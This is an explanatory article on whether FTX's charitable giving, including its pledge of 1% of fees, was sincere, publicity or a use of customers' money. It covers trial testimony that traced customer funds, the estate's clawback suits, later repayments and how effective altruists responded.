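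On 20 January 2026 Owens ruled that he could send the money to 1Day Sooner and that the trust had no credible basis for opposing it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-FTX Employee Can Give Bonus to Effective Altruism Group* (2026). She also sided with him on sanctions, or penalties for how the trust had conducted the dispute, and said the trust's efforts had harmed everyone involved, as Sullivan reported in *FTX Trust Hit With Sanctions After Ch. 11 Donation Fight Loss* (2026). The trust had called his request for sanctions a tactic to scare it off, according to Perera's *FTX Trust Fights To Claw Back $650K Charity Donation* (2025). The trust filed notice of an appeal to the federal district court in Delaware two days after the ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee's Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026).

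## Was the pledge charity, publicity or a use of customers' money?

Some people think Bankman-Fried was sincere about FTX's giving, some think it was advertising, and others think his motives hardly matter because the money belonged to customers. These judgments are usually about the larger gifts and do not always apply to the pledge of 1% of fees.

### Three views of the giving

Bankman-Fried is the main defender of his own sincerity. On 3 December 2022, three weeks after the bankruptcy, he told The Wall Street Journal that most of his donations were sincere. A spokesperson later told the paper that the donations came from trading profits, not customers' money, according to CryptoSlate's *FTX attempting to recover millions donated to charities*.

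Bankman-Fried's earlier life supports the view that his giving was sincere. According to Carleton University, he was already earning to give in his early 20s. He had no exchange to promote then, and giving away half a salary would have been an expensive way to build an image for later use. The gifts also paid for real work. The Good Food Institute had spent all of its two FTX grants by January 2023, and the Future Fund pledged $3.6 million to the company AVECRIS to develop a genetic vaccine platform.

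FTX's new managers saw the giving as publicity. In July 2023 the estate sued Bankman-Fried, Wang, Singh and Ellison, alleging that the foundation "served little purpose other than to enhance the public stature of Defendants" (Schwartz, 2023, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s brother included on FTX Foundation memo about buying an island*). In the life-sciences suit, filed the same week, its lawyers called the donations "personal aggrandizement" (The Block, 2023, *FTX administrators file to recover $71M from its philanthropic and life science*). In its suit against Bankman-Fried's parents, FTX Trading similarly alleged that gifts to Stanford and other causes seemed designed to raise the parents' professional and social standing.

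Seen as publicity, the donations earned trust, which attracted customers and investors. One FTX investor published an admiring profile saying that Bankman-Fried "was going to get filthy rich, for charity’s sake". Axios' *Sam Bankman-Fried's altruism failed* (2022) described this image as one of the main ways he gained credibility. A commentary in The NonProfit Times argued that "pledges are just public relations" and that effective altruism "gave Bankman-Fried his money’s worth". It also argued that "earning to give" encouraged people to use donations as a moral excuse for unethical business.

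The third view is that FTX gave away its customers' money, which would be wrong whether it wanted to do good or to get publicity. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety, announced that it would return a $1.25 million grant because the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Bankman-Fried came close to accepting this view in an interview after the collapse, when he agreed that what happened was "really bad" whatever he had intended.

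### What Bankman-Fried said about his motives

When FTX launched the pledge, Bankman-Fried said he had gone into crypto to give. PYMNTS's *Bankman-Fried’s Grand Charitable Announcements Don’t Turn Into Grants* quotes the company describing the 1% as only "a start". After the collapse he sounded more cynical, but it matters which kind of giving he meant.

In the Journal interview, he said a certain kind of pledge was "as much PR as anything else", and gave the example of promising $2,000 to "some brand name charity" in a promotion for FTX's business. The fee pledge does not fit that example well. By February 2022, FTX had earmarked $9.5 million from fees, almost 5,000 times as much, for causes that users would help choose. But the pledge's public counter did promote the business, so part of his reasoning would apply to it, although he did not say that the fee pledge was publicity.

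Another remark, from a separate interview after the collapse, fits the pledge better. Bankman-Fried said that much of corporate social responsibility was "bullshit" and that half of it "was always just branding", and agreed that he was not talking about effective altruism. A company's promise to give away 1% of its fees is a standard example of corporate social responsibility, while a founder's gifts from his own fortune are not. He did not mention the pledge, but by his own distinction, it was more likely than the Future Fund to have been branding.

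Bankman-Fried's most damaging statements came in private Twitter messages to the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper in November 2022. Piper asked whether "the ethics stuff" was "mostly a front". He said yes, then added that this was not all of it, "but it's a lot". Prosecutors later showed the messages to the jury over the defence's objections. The crypto critic Molly White reproduces them in *The FTX trial, day eleven*.

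Effective altruists disagreed about what Bankman-Fried had admitted. Some took him to mean that he had never believed in their movement. Others pointed out that Piper had been asking about moral limits, including his earlier statements that people should not do wrong for the sake of a greater good. The second reading fits the conversation better, but it hardly clears him, because someone who truly wants to do as much good as possible and only pretends to accept limits on how has a reason to take customers' money and give it away.

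It is hard to know how far to trust these messages. A prosecutor argued that they were likely to be truthful because Bankman-Fried thought he was speaking privately to someone he trusted. But in the same exchange he defended his claim that FTX never invested customers' deposits as "factually accurate", reasoning that, technically, Alameda had invested them. Given that reasoning, he could also have sounded sincere about charity without meaning it, or cynical in order to seem worldly.

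The projects Bankman-Fried funded are better evidence, and some of them count against the estate's claim that the foundation existed for show. Its lawyers called the foundation's projects "frequently misguided and sometimes dystopian". They cited a $30,000 grant for a book about working out "humans' utility functions", roughly a numerical measure of what people want, and a memo about buying the island nation of Nauru and building a bunker where effective altruists could survive a catastrophe. The lawyers said that Bankman-Fried's brother, Gabriel, had exchanged the memo with a foundation officer. His spokesperson replied that he had only received a link to it, according to The Block's *Bankman-Fried using company funds for criminal defense, FTX says* (2023). These would be strange choices for someone who wanted only to be admired, since funding a famous hospital would have won him more admiration.

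The estate also had a legal interest in calling the gifts publicity, because that would strengthen its clawback claims.

The fee pledge looks more like publicity than those grants do. FTX displayed the running total prominently but left very little evidence that it paid the money to charities. A company that cared only about the announcement would behave this way, but so would a disorganised company, and FTX was certainly disorganised.

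### Following the customers' money

The most detailed public evidence about where the money came from is Peter Easton's testimony at Bankman-Fried's trial on 18 October 2023. Easton, an accounting professor at the University of Notre Dame, had assisted the government's investigations of Enron and WorldCom. Prosecutors hired him to trace the money customers deposited with FTX. DL News' *Alameda, FTX spending spree ‘must have come from customer funds,’ accounting expert* reports that he worked with a team from the consulting firm Brattle Group and studied bank statements, loan documents, crypto wallets and the companies' databases.

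Easton compared what FTX owed customers with what it held for them. He also traced individual payments back through the accounts that had funded them. If an account didn't hold enough other money to cover a payment, at least the difference must have come from customers. For example, White reports that Easton attributed at least $384 million of a $500 million investment in the AI company Anthropic to customers.

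His chart showed the shortfall beginning around March 2021, about a month after FTX announced the pledge, according to CoinDesk's *‘Oh, Yes’: Accounting Prof Says Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX Definitely Mishandled Customers' Money* (2023). It may have begun earlier, since PYMNTS's *Accounting Witness Testifies Bankman-Fried Treated Customer Billions as Piggy Bank* dates it to "at least the first quarter of 2021". Either way, FTX was short of customers' money for nearly all the time the pledge was in effect.

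The gap between what FTX owed customers and what the bank accounts held was widest in June 2022, when customers were owed $11.3 billion and the accounts held $2.3 billion, according to Bloomberg. The Future Fund reported $132 million in grants and investments that month. By the end the gap was $8.8 billion, Unchained reported. The estate's investigators had reached a similar figure, about $8.7 billion, according to CryptoSlate's *FTX restructurers allege SBF, other execs knowingly commingled, misappropriated customer funds*.

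Easton told the jury that some of the missing money had gone to charity. Prosecutors asked him about donations along with property, loan repayments and other spending, and in almost every case he said most of the money had come from customers. The trial reports do not give a total for charity or list the charities he examined. He also gave examples of spending that FTX could have covered with its own money, so his evidence does not show that every gift came from customer deposits.

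Bankman-Fried's lawyers attacked the analysis in several ways:

- **Mixed money.** They argued that dollars in a shared account are interchangeable, so nobody can say which ones paid for what.
- **Missing assets.** They suggested that Easton had overlooked what Alameda held on other exchanges, had pledged as collateral for loans or had put into investments.
- **An error in a chart.** They found that he had included some deposits held at FTX in a graph meant to show only what Alameda owed.
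- **Choice of dates.** They asked whether a longer or shorter period would have changed his conclusions. He replied: "Absolutely not, and I’ve checked that out."

The point about mixed money is the most relevant to charity. Suppose an account holds $100 of a company's own money, a customer adds $50, and the company then donates $50. The customer paid for the gift if the newest money leaves first, but the company paid for it if the oldest does. An FBI accountant who testified the same day had assumed that the newest money left first, and the defence suggested that the opposite assumption could change her results.

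But the choice matters only while the company has enough money of its own. White compares FTX to a child who is given $5 for lunch, has no other money, and comes home hungry after buying a $1 candy bar. The lunch money must have paid for the candy. The missing assets do not support the defence either, because they might show that Alameda could eventually have repaid customers, but not that it had left their deposits alone.

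### Were the fees different?

Trading fees were more clearly FTX's own than any other money connected with the foundation, because customers had agreed to pay them. Customers had not agreed to let Alameda spend their deposits. FTX's revenue could easily have covered the amount it earmarked for charity.

The FTX Recovery Trust draws a similar contrast in its suit against Goodly Labs. According to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's summary of the trust's case, Bankman-Fried announced that at least 1% of fees would go to the foundation, but the foundation's "primary source of funds" was Alameda money mixed with customers' deposits. This is still an allegation, and it doesn't rule out some funding from fees.

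The difference between fees and deposits matters much less once a company cannot pay what it owes. At its 2021 rate, FTX would have needed almost nine years of revenue, with no expenses, to cover the $9 billion shortfall that Easton found for June 2022. Any fees it gave away could not be used to repay customers. The pledge may have been an honest promise by a solvent company in February 2021, but within weeks FTX could not afford to give anything away.

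Easton traced customers' deposits, but nobody appears to have traced the fee money separately. The accounts behind the foundation's grants mixed fees with deposits, and anyone trying to separate them would have had to choose between the same accounting assumptions that the lawyers argued over at trial.

FTX may also have earmarked the 1% but never paid it, in which case the pledge neither helped charities nor added to customers' losses. The charge that the pledge gave away customers' money can be true only if FTX made the payments, and there is little evidence that it did.

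Even if FTX paid all $9.5 million, that was about 0.1% of the final $8.8 billion gap. All the group's gifts to charity, a little over $200 million, came to just over 2% of it. The giving could have done more harm by making FTX look trustworthy, because people who trusted the exchange left far larger sums there. No one knows how many people chose FTX because of its giving.

### Repayment and the solvency argument

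The estate had repaid customers about $10 billion by July 2026 and then paid another $900 million. Part of the money came from selling investments that had risen in value, including the stake in Anthropic.

These repayments did not restore what many customers had lost. The bankruptcy court valued their claims at the prices of November 2022, when the crypto market was depressed. A customer with one bitcoin on FTX had a claim for about $17,000, plus interest. Bitcoin passed $100,000 in December 2024, and at that price a customer repaid in full could buy back only a fraction of the coin.

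Bankman-Fried has long argued that FTX was short of cash but had enough assets to pay everyone. His early evidence was poor. In January 2023 he cited the Bahamian securities regulator's statement that it had seized FTX crypto worth more than $3.5 billion. According to White's *Annotated*, FTX's American managers called that valuation "reckless in the extreme" and thought the assets would sell for $167 million at most. The later repayments make his argument look stronger, but they depended on years of recovery work and on rising markets.

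The courts have not accepted repaying customers as an excuse. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023. Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024, comparing him to a thief who bets stolen money in Las Vegas, wins, and expects a lighter sentence for paying it back. Bankman-Fried lost his appeal in 2026 and has asked the Supreme Court to take the case.

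The same reasoning applies to the donations. Customers bore the risk that the money would never come back, and nobody had asked their permission. Some assets later rose in value, but that does not mean customers had agreed to finance a foundation.

The jury found that Bankman-Fried had defrauded FTX's customers, but it did not have to decide why the foundation existed or whether he cared about the causes he funded. The claim that the foundation was mainly for show comes from the estate's lawsuits.

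### How effective altruists judged it

Leading effective altruists did not defend the giving by saying it had done good. In November 2022 MacAskill wrote that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, he had betrayed both the customers and the movement. MacAskill also said that effective altruists should strongly oppose the idea that good ends justify such means.

Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose money supports Open Philanthropy, tweeted that effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's unethical behaviour or given him a convenient way to rationalise it. He added that "either is bad" (Fortune, 2022).

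MacAskill was right that the movement's leaders had warned against this kind of reasoning, but the messages to Piper suggest that Bankman-Fried could repeat the warning without believing it. It is harder to choose between Moskovitz's two explanations, because Bankman-Fried could have made the same gifts whether he took the money believing it would do more good elsewhere or took it for himself and found a noble reason afterwards.
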